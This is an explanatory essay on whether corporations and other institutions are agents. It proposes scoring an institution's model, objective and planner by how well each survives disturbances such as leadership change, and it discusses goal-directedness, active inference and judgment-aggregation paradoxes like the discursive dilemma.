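# Are Corporations and Other Institutions Agents? Models, Objectives, Planners and the Test of Persistence

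## What it means to ask whether a company is an agent

Group agency is the idea that an organised body of people, such as a company, a court or a state, can have aims, form a view of its situation and act on that view, over and above what its members each do. People routinely talk as if this were true. "The company decided to close the plant" has the same grammar as "Maria decided to sell the car", and most newspaper readers would find it unremarkable. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and organisational researchers disagree about whether a company can literally decide anything, or whether such sentences are shorthand for what some directors did in a meeting and what their staff did afterwards.

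### Three questions about one company

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether the company is an agent. This is a question about how the company works, namely whether the company itself has something that amounts to an aim and whether the closure happened because it served that aim.

Whether the company is a legal person is a separate question. A legal person is an entity that the law allows to hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts and go to court. Statute and registration determine which entities qualify, without any inquiry into their aims. A shell company that owns one flat and employs nobody is a legal person, although nothing in it makes plans. A smuggling ring can plan years ahead without being a legal person. In an ordinary business, too, the legal company and the working organisation are different things. Gindis and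 Micheler (2024), in *Institutional theory for corporate law*, complain that scholars of company law have focused so narrowly on the board that they have lost touch with the economic organisation the company exists to support. When the plant closes, that organisation loses a building and a few hundred people, but the legal company may be unchanged.

Economists often ask a different question, which is whether to treat the company as a single unit in a model. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, reports that many readers took the economist Douglass North's statement that "organizations are players" as a definition of an organisation. North told Hodgson in correspondence that he had meant it as an abstraction for analysing the socio-economic system as a whole, and he accepted that organisations have their own players and rules inside them. So an economist who treats an airline as one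 player setting fares takes no position on whether the airline has aims. A colleague studying pilots' pay will model the people in the same airline, and neither need be mistaken.

The word "agent" is also ambiguous. In law and economics it often means someone who acts on another's behalf. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* describes the classic account of corporate governance, in which executives are the shareholders' agents and owe them a fiduciary duty (a duty to put someone else's interests first). A chief executive can be an agent in this sense whether or not the company is an agent in any sense. In the philosophical question, an agent is a system that pursues objectives by using a model of its surroundings to choose actions, and it need not act on anyone else's behalf.

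### A robot in a kitchen

A simple machine shows what the philosophical definition of an agent requires. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011) with Christian List, a book central to the present debate, describes a kitchen robot that finds cans and puts them in a bin. In a related example, the robot sets fallen bottles upright. The bottles differ in size, shape, distance and direction, and the robot has to adjust its behaviour to these differences so that, "things going well", the bottle ends up standing. To do this, it needs wheels and grippers, but also something that registers what each new scene is like.

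Suppose an engineer opens the kitchen robot and finds two unlabelled inner states, one a goal and the other a representation. She can tell which is which by moving a can from the table to the floor. The representation changes when the can moves, and the robot's path changes with it. The goal stays the same wherever the cans are, and the robot keeps working until none are left outside the bin. A well-made robot corrects its representation when it doesn't match the kitchen, but changes the kitchen when the kitchen doesn't match its goal.

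Mistakes help to distinguish the robot's representations from its goals. If the engineer props up a photograph of a can, the robot may drive over and grab at the paper because it wrongly represents the photograph as a can, though its goal hasn't changed. The robot also keeps its goal when it can't achieve it. It is still organised to bin a can behind the refrigerator, even if its gripper can't reach it.

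*Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) quotes the general definition of an agent that List and Pettit build on examples like this one. An agent has representational states that depict how things are and motivational states that specify how it "requires things to be". It can also process the two together so that it acts suitably whenever its environment fails to match its motivational states. The definition doesn't mention brains or circuits, and a state counts as a goal because of what it does.

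The engineer's test also applies to the plant. The candidate representation might be a set of accounts showing that the plant is losing money, and the candidate goal might be a target return on capital. The test asks whether the decision would have changed if the accounts had shown a profit. If the chairman disliked the town and the plant was going to close whatever the figures, then the accounts played no part in the decision, even if the press release cited them prominently.

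### Model, objective and planner

The robot example illustrates three working parts of an agent. The *model* is whatever in the system carries information about its surroundings and changes when the evidence changes. The *objective* is a condition that the system acts to bring about or keep, and whose absence prompts corrective action. The *planner* is the process that uses the model and the objective to choose an action. The robot needs little planning because it does only one thing, but a company choosing between closing a plant, selling it and cutting its hours would plainly need more.

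Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a definition with the same three parts. A system engages in what he calls agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. More specifically, it uses a model of how its possible actions lead to outcomes, and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria. The definition isn't specific to machines, and Carlsmith's standard examples are human ones, such as planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down.

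The definition excludes much of what people loosely describe as "trying". A thermostat does not qualify, and neither does a forest fire, even though a fire brings about much the same result across many kinds of wood and weather, because neither one does anything close enough to planning. Companies have plenty of thermostat-like machinery too. A shop that reorders soap whenever the count on the shelf falls below forty is following a trigger, and if every act of a company were like that, the case for calling it an agent would be weak. But the line is hard to draw. Carlsmith compares planning a trip with pulling a hand off a hot stove, then points out that all complex thinking consists of many simple if-then steps. He sees similarity to the trip-planning case as a matter of degree.

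He also excludes systems that merely produce plans, such as a text-generating program that writes an excellent business plan when asked for one. The program does not choose that output to promote an objective of its own. Similarly, a company's strategy document is evidence of a planner only if it has some influence on what the company goes on to do.

Carlsmith does not require the objectives to be simple, written down as a mathematical function, or constant across circumstances. The system need not plan all the time, and a planner may be made up of many interacting parts that are not planners themselves. Nor does he require any particular inner mechanism, as long as the system comes *close enough* to the two steps to justify predicting its behaviour as if it went through them. All of these allowances make it easier for institutions to meet the definition, since their objectives are often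 muddled and their model of the world may sit in a sales database, apart from the people who make the decisions. In a footnote, Carlsmith classes nations, corporations and parent-teacher organisations as agent-like systems whose central components are human agents. He does not argue for this there, so the footnote shows that the classification comes naturally to someone who holds this definition, but gives no independent reason to accept it.

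### What an institution is

Hodgson defines institutions as integrated systems of rules that structure social interactions, which includes languages, money and table manners as well as firms and states. Organisations are one kind of institution. The difference matters for agency because the English language has many rules but no apparent objective, and nobody seriously proposes that it makes plans. The plausible candidates for agency are organisations such as companies, courts, ministries, universities and churches.

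Seumas Miller's *Social Institutions*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an institution of this sort as a structure of differentiated roles occupied by people. Tasks and the rules for performing them define the roles. The roles also depend on one another. An accounts clerk cannot properly pay an invoice until someone in purchasing has approved it, and neither can do much if nobody has ordered anything. Some roles usually carry authority over others. An informal culture also develops around the formal structure and can shape much of what people do. Miller's examples include secretiveness and sticking by one's mates.

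An organisation is different from a mere set of people. Today's passengers on the 8.15 bus are one set, and tomorrow's will be another. Hodgson objects to a later definition by North and two co-authors, in which organisations consist of "specific groups of individuals", because an organisation keeps its identity as individuals come and go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the similar point that if the Senate had confirmed somebody other than Brett Kavanaugh, the Supreme Court of the United States would have been the same institution with a different member.

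In *Bureaucracy* (1921), the sociologist Max Weber described how a structure outlasts the people in it, and his description still fits most large organisations. Duties belong to the office, and an office, once established, tends to continue and pass to another incumbent. Officials work from written files, which they preserve in original or draft. They follow general rules that a newcomer can learn, and they keep the organisation's money and equipment apart from their own. When a manager retires, the successor takes over the post, its powers and the records of what earlier managers found out and promised. Weber thought this arrangement historically unusual. In many older empires, the ruler carried out the most important measures through companions and court servants, whose commissions he made up for each case, so when one of them died there was no defined post for anyone to fill.

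However, institutions still depend partly on the people in them. Miller remarks that the British government during the Second World War reflected Winston Churchill's character to some extent, and Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions*, observes that institutions differ in how sensitive they are to changes in personnel. Durability alone also does not make something an agent. The rules of chess, for example, have outlasted generations of players but have never pursued anything. An organisation's roles, rules and records allow a model, an objective and a planner to exist outside the head of one particular person.

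Hodgson defines a firm by its capacity to produce goods or services, because a firm defined by actually producing them would stop existing whenever its workers went on holiday. In the same way, a company can be an agent during an August in which it decides nothing, provided that it still has the means to notice a problem and respond to it in September.

### What agency does not require

Agency in this sense does not require consciousness. The kitchen robot has a goal and a representation, and we need not suppose that it is conscious. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that companies, courts and whole states are agents, but tentatively argues, against the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that they have no conscious experience. He draws on integrated information theory, a much-discussed theory of consciousness. If List is right on both counts, some of the most powerful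 agents there are have no conscious experience. The case for their agency does not depend on his being right about experience.

Moral responsibility also requires more than agency. Dai reports that List and Pettit hold an agent responsible only if it faces a choice between options that can be right or wrong, can understand and judge those options, and has the control needed to choose between them. The robot is an agent, but nobody can sensibly blame it because it cannot judge whether binning a can is right. A company might in principle also be an agent without being morally responsible. Legal status is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency, as the smuggling ring and the shell company show.

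Some philosophers require more of an agent than this. Dai calls the robot's kind of agency "mechanistic" and contrasts it with a "volitional" view, which draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor and holds that an agent actively makes decisions in accordance with its own desires. She argues that AI systems fail the volitional test, and a company may well fail it too. The thinner definition has the advantage of leaving the question open until someone has looked at how companies work. But calling a company an agent in this thinner sense means less than many people will assume.

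### The main answers

Unlike the kitchen robot, which contains no one who could be the true owner of its goal, a company has parts that are already agents. Its directors, managers and machinists each have a model of the world and several objectives, and any of them might be the one who really made the decision. The main answers to whether a company is an agent differ on what this implies.

List (2021) is among those who hold that organised collectives such as corporations, courts and states can function as goal-directed agents in their own right. According to the deflationary account, only the members act, and talk of what an institution intends is really about individuals in their roles. Others treat agency as a matter of degree. A commenter on the online essay *Decomposing agency*, for instance, proposes judging it by how well a system holds together under disruption. Still others think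 agency depends on the observer, so that a company is an agent when somebody can predict it better by treating it as one.

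## How persistence can serve as a measure of agency

Under the *persistence criterion*, a system is an agent to the degree that its model, objective and planner keep working through disturbance, or recover after it. A disturbance is a change that tests these parts, such as staff turnover, a new leader, a market shock or a reorganisation. The criterion specifies these three working parts of an agent because a company can hold together in other ways that have little to do with agency. It can keep its name, head office and stock-exchange listing for fifty years while its directors lose track of their markets and drift from one aim to the next.

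No published work appears to state the criterion in terms of those three parts. This version combines an older literature on goal-directed behaviour, recent philosophy of groups and a theory from neuroscience called active inference. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, come closest. They propose grading software agents on preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task), independent operation (how far it gets without asking a person) and goal persistence (whether it keeps its goal but changes its strategy when it meets an obstacle). They offer these as a starting point and report no measurements. Their list omits the system's model of the world.

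Computer scientists also use the word "persistent" more loosely. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists persistence alongside autonomy, goal-directedness and an open environment, and uses the term for a system that runs for a long time and accumulates experience. Under the persistence criterion, running for a long time counts toward agency only if the system's model, objective and planner survive.

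### Persistence and plasticity

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers and biologists wanted to describe purposeful behaviour without assuming a mind behind it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, credit Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel with identifying its two hallmarks. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a path towards a goal after being knocked off it. *Plasticity* is the tendency to find such a path from many different starting points. A sea turtle heading for the beach where it hatched shows both: it corrects its course when it strays, and it can set out from almost anywhere.

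Neither hallmark requires a conscious intention, as *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) states explicitly. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, argues that thermostats, torpedoes, foraging animals and people pursuing their goals share one kind of organisation. So we have no obvious reason to rule out companies as agents in advance.

Unfortunately, a marble in a bowl also has both hallmarks. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim, and rolls back if flicked. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Nagel tried to solve it by requiring the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this condition "somewhat obscure", and Bedau considers several readings of it but finds none that succeeds.

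Requiring a system to have at least two independent variables excludes the marble, but not a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature. Requiring two independent forces to restore the goal state admits a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it, even though adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a purpose. If the forces must also act in coordination, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so does a textbook case of goal-directedness, the system that keeps the water in a mammal's blood at about 90%. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it without coordinating, since each responds only to the state of the blood. Nagel later required the balance to come from the way the system is put together. A steam engine with a speed governor meets this condition, because the balance disappears when someone unhitches the governor. But a marble in a bowl also meets it, because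 the marble stops returning to the centre when someone smashes the bowl.

Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to be purely descriptive and leaves out value. Babcock and McShea accept that a marble in a bowl is goal-directed, but they hold that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that the marble has very little of it.

The division into model, objective and planner rules out the marble more easily than Nagel's conditions did. Unlike the kitchen robot, the marble contains nothing that represents its surroundings, so it has no model or planner to preserve. A thermostat is harder to rule out, because it has a sensor and a set temperature and will turn the heating on through twenty winters. If endurance were all that mattered, it would get the highest score. The criterion therefore needs a condition that a system must meet before its endurance counts. Carlsmith's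 definition of planning provides one, and because it excludes thermostats, a thermostat scores zero for its planner however reliably it works.

The older literature also helps explain why a score needs a named disturbance. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor, a condition that a system tends towards from a range of nearby conditions called the attractor's *basin*. The system automatically compensates for a push that leaves it inside the basin, but a larger push may send it elsewhere. A company might survive the loss of its chief executive and a bad quarter, then collapse when half its engineers leave in the same month. Describing such a company as robust or fragile would be misleading without naming the disturbance.

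### Robustness in a group

Unlike the turtle, which has one body and one brain, a company has members who resign and retire. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, holds that a group agent has a "kinematics", a settled basis for updating its attitudes as circumstances vary, and that this basis must survive changes of personnel. He distinguishes *situational robustness*, behaving as an agent across varied circumstances, from *internal robustness*, doing so despite variation in the parts that realise the agent, such as the members' private attitudes.

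Pettit's contrasting case is a crowd on a beach. A child is drowning and nobody can manage the rescue alone, so the bathers form a human chain into the water and save the child. They have acted together for a shared goal. But Pettit thinks there may be no answer to what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. The group has a plan for this rescue, but nothing in its organisation settles how it would make other plans, so we could only guess what the individuals would come up with.

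A lifeboat station has rules about when to launch, a duty roster and a way of choosing between two calls for help, so someone who knew its procedures could roughly predict what it would do in circumstances it has never faced. This is situational robustness. The station is also internally robust if it would do much the same with a new coxswain and a crew half of whom joined last month. An institution can have one kind of robustness without the other. A family firm, for example, may handle every change in its market while its founder is alive but become helpless soon after the founder dies.

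### A boundary that maintains itself

The commenter who wanted to judge agency by how well a system holds together under disruption was drawing on active inference, a theory on which living things act to keep themselves in the states that they expect to be in. In this theory, an agent is a boundary that maintains itself. The boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside in a statistical sense. If $i$ stands for the inside, $e$ for the surroundings and $b$ for the blanket, then

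$$p(i, e \mid b) = p(i \mid b)\,p(e \mid b).$$

Once you know the state of the blanket, you can learn nothing more about the inside by studying the surroundings. For example, if customers affect a factory only through its order book, someone who has read the order book learns nothing more about the factory by interviewing the customers.

Supporters argue that a boundary can't last in a changing world unless the system behind it learns about that world and acts on what it learns. A rock seems to be a counterexample, since its boundary may last for millions of years. They reply that a rock is all boundary and has no interior, because a push on its surface moves the whole rock. This isn't very convincing, because anyone can draw a line just below the surface and find that the equation holds for whatever lies inside. A black hole is an even harder case, and at least one supporter has speculated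 that it might be an agent whose actions are all internal. The claim about learning also has a problem, since bacteria in a perfectly uniform fluid could lose their sensing machinery over many generations and go on repairing themselves.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue more generally that pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit the theory's statistical descriptions, so these descriptions can't by themselves identify the systems that produce their own boundaries. They also think that a tendency to restore some preferred state is too permissive a test of agency, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all have that tendency.

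The persistence criterion still emphasizes maintenance but doesn't require a boundary. This is convenient for institutions, whose boundaries are often unclear (a franchisee, for example, may or may not count as part of the company). The criterion also gives rocks and black holes a score of zero on all three parts. They last because little can damage them, and nothing in them detects or repairs damage.

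### A measure for each part

The analyst must name the system, the disturbance and the time span before measuring agency. "Agency of a retailer" is too vague to score, but "agency of this retailer over the two years after its chief executive left" is specific enough. These choices can change the result. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) measures agency in a small simulated world and states that its measures depend on the time horizon and on where the analyst draws the system's boundary.

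**The model** should be scored on how well it works, since its contents ought to change. A company that still holds exactly the beliefs about its customers that it held five years ago has preserved a document and lost a model. So the analyst takes facts that were new at the time, such as next quarter's demand or a rival's price cut, and finds the share that the institution got right before the disturbance ($A_0$) and after it ($A_1$). The score is

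$$M = \min\left(1, \frac{A_1}{A_0}\right).$$

A ratio can make a bad forecaster look good. An institution whose accuracy falls from 10% to 9% scores 0.9, the same as one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, so the score should appear with the raw percentages. The ratio is also undefined when the institution had no model to begin with, and it is sensible to score that case as zero.

**The objective**, by contrast, should stay the same after the disturbance, other things being equal. Mission statements are weak evidence of this, since almost any decision is compatible with "serving our customers". Trade-offs, such as choosing between protecting the dividend and keeping a plant open, are more informative. The analyst collects matched cases from before and after the disturbance and calculates the share that the institution settled the same way. *Agency from a causal perspective* has a related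 measure of coherence, which is how similar a system's goal is across its decisions, and mentions governments that pursue large infrastructure projects for decades.

It can be hard to tell from the trade-offs which objective a system is pursuing. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. Wright inferred that their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant, which experiments with artificial lamps can reveal. The plankton benefit in some other way, which Wright thought was a steady supply of oxygen and Okasha thinks is more likely the avoidance of predators. Similarly, a company that appears to pursue profit may be tracking its share price. Cases in which an action would raise one but not the other are useful for telling which it is.

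Promises provide some of the best trade-offs for testing persistence. According to *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, only evidence of how a group deals with others can in practice establish that it is an agent, and the groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments. If that is right, studying forecasts alone would never be enough. An analyst can check whether a company honours a supply contract after the price has moved against it, and whether it did so under the previous management.

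**The planner** connects the model and the objective, so the test is to change one of them and see whether the action changes in a way that suits the institution's own objective. For example, production should fall if the demand forecast drops, and prices should come down if the board decides to favour growth over margin. The score is the share of cases in which the action changes suitably. A cigarette company can score highly, because the score doesn't depend on whether the objective is good.

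This test is easy to misapply. An institution that always does the same thing may look decisive, but that adds nothing to its planner score. *General agents contain world models* (2025) raises a related problem with an earlier theorem about agents and their models, which is that a system could meet the theorem's conditions by taking the same action in every state. The same paper warns against circularity. An analyst who tests the planner by altering the model has already assumed that the model exists, so the planner score can't also prove it.

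The remaining mistake is to credit an institution with choices that somebody else makes. Tsiokos deliberately includes a case that invites this mistake in his simulation. He measures control in bits, where one bit is enough to choose reliably between two outcomes. A system that followed an outside schedule appeared to have one bit of control if the analyst treated the schedule as the system's own action, and none if the analyst correctly treated it as external. A subsidiary that changes its prices when head office sends a new list is in much the same position. In other runs, a repair mechanism made an unstable object stable, which is different from giving it control over outside events.

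Since the criterion allows for recovery, the analyst should also record how long recovery takes and how far the system strays in the meantime. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, did this for patterns in Lenia, a simulated grid on which blobs of activity move while roughly keeping their shape. They took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed pattern to find how much its form normally varies. Then they hid parts of the grid from the pattern, and counted it as recovered once its average distance from the typical form, over five successive frames, was back within the normal range. They recorded how long this took and how distorted the pattern became before it recovered. For a company, the equivalent would be the number of quarters before its forecasts are as good as usual, and how bad they were in the worst of those quarters.

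Many of the patterns also changed direction as they recovered, and large turns happened only during long, distorted recoveries. Cool and colleagues suggest that the patterns kept their form by letting their heading change. An organisation might likewise survive a crisis by giving up its purpose. It would still count as having survived, but its score on objectives should fall.

### A company with a new chief executive

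The following numbers are invented. A listed company replaces its chief executive, and an analyst compares the two years before the change with the two years after. The company got 80 out of 100 new facts about its markets right before the change and 72 out of 100 afterwards. In 12 of 20 matched trade-offs, each with four realistic options, it made the same choice as before. It also responded suitably in 20 of the 25 cases where a forecast or a target changed and a competent planner would have responded.

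The comparison case is a shell company with a charter but no staff, and the disturbance is that its owner sells all the shares.

| Part | Listed company | Score | Shell company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 72% accuracy, down from 80% | 0.9 | Nobody forecasts anything | 0 |
| Objective | 12 of 20 trade-offs settled alike | 0.6 | The charter reads the same | 1 |
| Planner | 20 of 25 suitable responses | 0.8 | Nobody acts | 0 |

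The listed company has kept its knowledge of the market and most of its ability to act on it, but its aims have shifted. The 0.6 is only a rough estimate of how much, because 12 matches in 20 trade-offs would be unsurprising if the true figure were anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. If each trade-off had four options, a company choosing at random would match about a quarter of the time, so 0.6 is well above chance, but with only two options chance would give 0.5. The analyst also needs to know how consistent the company is when its leadership hasn't changed. If it settled only 70% of its trade-offs consistently under the old chief executive, the new one is responsible for little of the inconsistency.

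The shell's perfect score of 1 for its objective is in a sense absurd, since nobody at the shell acts to bring anything about. It shows only that anyone who consulted the charter would find the same objective each year. The score belongs in the table because real institutions have charters too, and people may be tempted to treat an unchanging statement of purpose as evidence of a steady aim.

### Why one number is not enough

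An agent needs a model, an objective and a planner. Even a perfect model does nothing without a planner, and a planner with no objective has no basis for choosing. Taking the mean of the three scores is therefore misleading, because a strong part can make up for a missing one. The mean is 0.77 for the listed company and 0.33 for the shell, but this doesn't make the shell a third of an agent.

The minimum is better in this respect. It gives the shell 0 and the listed company 0.6, and it draws attention to the part most likely to fail. A geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, also gives the shell 0 but gives the listed company about 0.76. The minimum is probably the best choice for an analyst who has to report a single number, because it is easy to understand and hard to inflate.

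All of these summaries hide which component has changed. Suppose a second company scores 0.6 for its model, 0.9 for its objective and 0.8 for its planner. Its mean and minimum are the same as those of the listed company, but the two have changed in very different ways. The listed company has kept its knowledge but changed its aims, so a supplier who has just signed a ten-year contract would worry about its intentions. With the second company, the supplier would worry about solvency, because the company has the same aims as before but no longer understands its market.

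The scores aren't in the same units either. The model score is a ratio of accuracies, while the objective score is a share of matched decisions, and neither can be converted into the other. Even taking the minimum of the scores assumes that 0.6 on one scale is worse than 0.8 on another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes a similar point about software agents. It treats persistence as several different things, including memory of past episodes, a record of an unfinished task, a learned skill and lasting authority to act, and argues that none of these can substitute for another. For example, an insolvent company's archive may still be intact when its directors lose the power to sign cheques.

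So the result should be the whole profile, along with the disturbance, the time span and the raw counts. This makes institutions harder to rank, but a ranking based on an arbitrary average wouldn't be very useful.

### Support, short lives and changes of mind

Some institutions last only because an outsider supports them, such as a state bank whose losses the finance ministry covers every year. The money alone shouldn't count against the bank's agency, since every agent depends on something it doesn't make, and a person without food soon stops planning. But if the ministry's economists also wrote the bank's forecasts and the minister chose its borrowers, the bank might score well on all three parts even though they belonged to a larger system that includes the ministry. Keeping the subsidy while removing the ministry's forecasts and lending decisions would show whether the bank has those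 parts itself.

An institution can rely on outside guidance and still steer itself. Babcock and McShea hold that direction always comes from outside the thing directed. Dung beetles can roll their dung in a straight line by the light of the Milky Way, and they lost their way when researchers fitted them with shields that blocked the sky. But a beetle has its own machinery for using the sky, and a company that steers by published interest rates likewise does its own steering. López-Díaz and Gershenson would demand more, because they distinguish standards that arise within a system from those that come from a user, as a thermostat's do. On that view, a bank would have to generate its own lending priorities as well as follow them. The persistence criterion doesn't require an institution to generate its own objective. A founder or a parliament may supply it, and it counts as the institution's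 own if the institution goes on correcting its course by it without further prompting.

Short-lived groups present a different difficulty. An emergency committee might meet on Monday, direct a flood response with great skill and disband on Thursday, and it would be odd to deny that it was an agent because it lasted only three days. Pettit says that a group may not survive long enough to update its attitudes, but it must be *able* to do so across a range of possible circumstances. The criterion is therefore a capacity, and a long record is evidence of it. For the committee, the analyst has to ask what it would have done if the river had risen on the other side of town, or if its chair had fallen ill. Its minutes and procedures may provide an answer, whereas there was no comparable procedure on the beach.

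An institution that changes its goal for good reasons is harder to assess. Suppose a charity is set up to eliminate a disease, succeeds, and turns to another disease. Its new spending decisions match few of its old ones, so its objective score falls sharply, although it has arguably behaved as an intelligent agent should. A high score could also be a bad sign, for example if the charity had kept funding clinics for the eliminated disease.

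One solution is to score the deeper objective. If the charity's aim was always to reduce childhood disease, then the switch follows from that aim and a new fact, so the analyst should count it as a success for the planner. But almost any change looks consistent if the objective is described abstractly enough. A tobacco firm that moves into insurance could say that it had always been in the business of managing risk. The analyst therefore has to write down the deeper objective before the disturbance, based on decisions the institution has already made, and then keep to it. If those decisions fit two descriptions equally well, the analyst should report a score for each. Some changes of aim don't serve any deeper aim, and an institution that makes one has become a somewhat different agent, even if the change was for the better.

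### Agents as loops that gather resources

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, gives a more dynamic account, in which an agent is what results when a planner's plans improve its ability to plan. For example, someone walking while looking at their phone looks up to find the door handle, and what they see improves their next plan. Over longer periods, a planner in this loop accumulates money, power and knowledge, and may recruit other agents to its goals. Kokotajlo compares the loop to fire, which turns heat and fuel into more heat. He accepts that his definition doesn't fully match the ordinary idea of an agent, but thinks it picks out something important.

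His account and the persistence criterion agree about many successful companies, but they measure different things. A monastery that has kept the same rule, a community of forty monks and a well-run farm for three centuries would score highly for persistence, though its loop barely grows. A start-up that has changed its business four times in five years, attracting ten times as much capital each time, would have an impressive loop but score poorly for keeping the same objective.

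The loop does help explain why some institutions keep their parts working. A retailer that spends some of its profit on stock records and on training its buyers will probably make better forecasts next year, earn more from them, and be able to pay for a replacement when its best buyer leaves. The loop may not preserve the retailer's objective in the same way, since the easiest way to raise more capital is sometimes to promise new investors something different.

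## How an organisation forms and keeps a picture of the world

The kitchen robot gets its picture of the room from one set of sensors. A company has to build its picture from the judgements of many people, who have seen different things and often disagree. It then has to keep the picture usable after some of those people leave. Either step can go wrong. Sensible members can reach contradictory conclusions by voting, and a factory that has learned to build something cheaply can lose that ability within a few years.

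### Three votes and a contradiction

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Three workers answer as follows.

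| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the cost bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

Each worker is consistent. Worker 1, for example, thinks the measure wouldn't work, which is reason enough to keep the pay rise. But each worker rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one while the proposal fails unanimously. If the company adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the danger is serious, that the measure would work, that the cost is bearable and that it shouldn't buy the measure. Yet it has already agreed that it should buy the measure if all three premises are true. A planner that relied on this model could justify either decision.

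Pettit calls the problem the *discursive dilemma*. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had earlier described a version of it in courts. In a panel of three judges, a majority can find that there was a valid contract, and a majority can find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that the contradiction needs at least three connected judgements. Any two majorities in the same group share at least one member, so their judgements can contradict each other only if that member holds contradictory views. Three majorities need not share a member, and in the workers' case nobody belongs to all three of the majorities that passed the premises.

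Such conflicts needn't be rare. If three people answered the three premises by tossing coins, their votes would conflict about one time in twelve. In a large company where 60% of the staff accept each premise, and each person judges the premises independently, all three would win a majority, but only about 22% of the staff would accept all three. In practice, people who accept one premise are often more likely to accept the others, which makes a conflict less likely.

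### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent group judgments if it has to meet a few conditions that look modest. The theorem applies when a group votes on at least two separate propositions, on whether both are true, and on the denial that both are true.

The group's judgements must be *complete*, which means that it accepts either each proposition or its negation. They must be *consistent*, so it never accepts both, and *deductively closed*, so it accepts whatever follows from the things it already accepts. The rule that produces these judgements must also satisfy three conditions:

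- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements, as long as each member's own judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which judgements.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

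Here is the proof for three members. Let $P$ be the claim that the danger is serious and $Q$ the claim that the measure would work. One member accepts both, another accepts only $P$, and the third accepts only $Q$. So two members accept $P$, two accept $Q$, and two accept that $P$ and $Q$ are not both true.

Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect for every proposition. The group must therefore accept $P$, $Q$ and "not both" together, or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that $P$ and $Q$ are both true, and deductive closure then requires it to accept $P$, which it has rejected.

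The same argument works for any larger odd number of members. With an even number, it's enough to suppose that half the members think $P$ and $Q$ are both true and half think they aren't both true. These two opposing views have equal support, so the group must accept both views or neither.

The proof never assumes that a majority wins, so requiring two-thirds support or unanimity doesn't avoid its conclusion. Giving senior members extra votes doesn't help either. List describes a later theorem by Pauly and van Hees that drops anonymity but keeps the other conditions, and the only rules that satisfy them are dictatorships, in which one particular member's judgements always become the group's.

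### Ways out and what they cost

Real groups do reach consistent views, so they must be giving up at least one of the conditions. Perhaps the most natural solution is to vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. This *premise-based procedure* gives up systematicity, because only the votes on the premises count. In the workers' case, it commits the company to buying the safety measure. The drawback is that all three members oppose buying it.

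The premise-based procedure also gives members a reason to misreport their views. Worker 1 thinks the danger is serious but doesn't want the measure. By voting "no" on the danger, Worker 1 can defeat that premise by two votes to one and keep the pay rise. Workers 2 and 3 could do much the same with other premises, so the company's official view of an electrical hazard could depend on how much its members want a pay rise. List reports a proof that a rule prevents this kind of manipulation only if it judges each proposition separately, which the premise-based procedure doesn't do.

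Voting only on the conclusion also avoids the contradiction, but the company would then have no view on whether the danger is serious, and so no model to support its decision.

Groups often take their votes months apart. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Under *sequential voting*, if a new majority vote conflicts with earlier judgements, the group overrides the vote and accepts what those judgements imply.

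The outcome then depends on the order of the votes. If the workers vote on the three premises first, the company buys the measure. If they first reject the purchase, and then agree that the danger is serious and that the measure works, the company has to conclude that the cost is unbearable, although two of the three workers think it's bearable. If they reject the purchase first but leave the danger until last, the company has to conclude that there is no serious danger. Whoever sets the agenda can choose which of these conclusions the company reaches.

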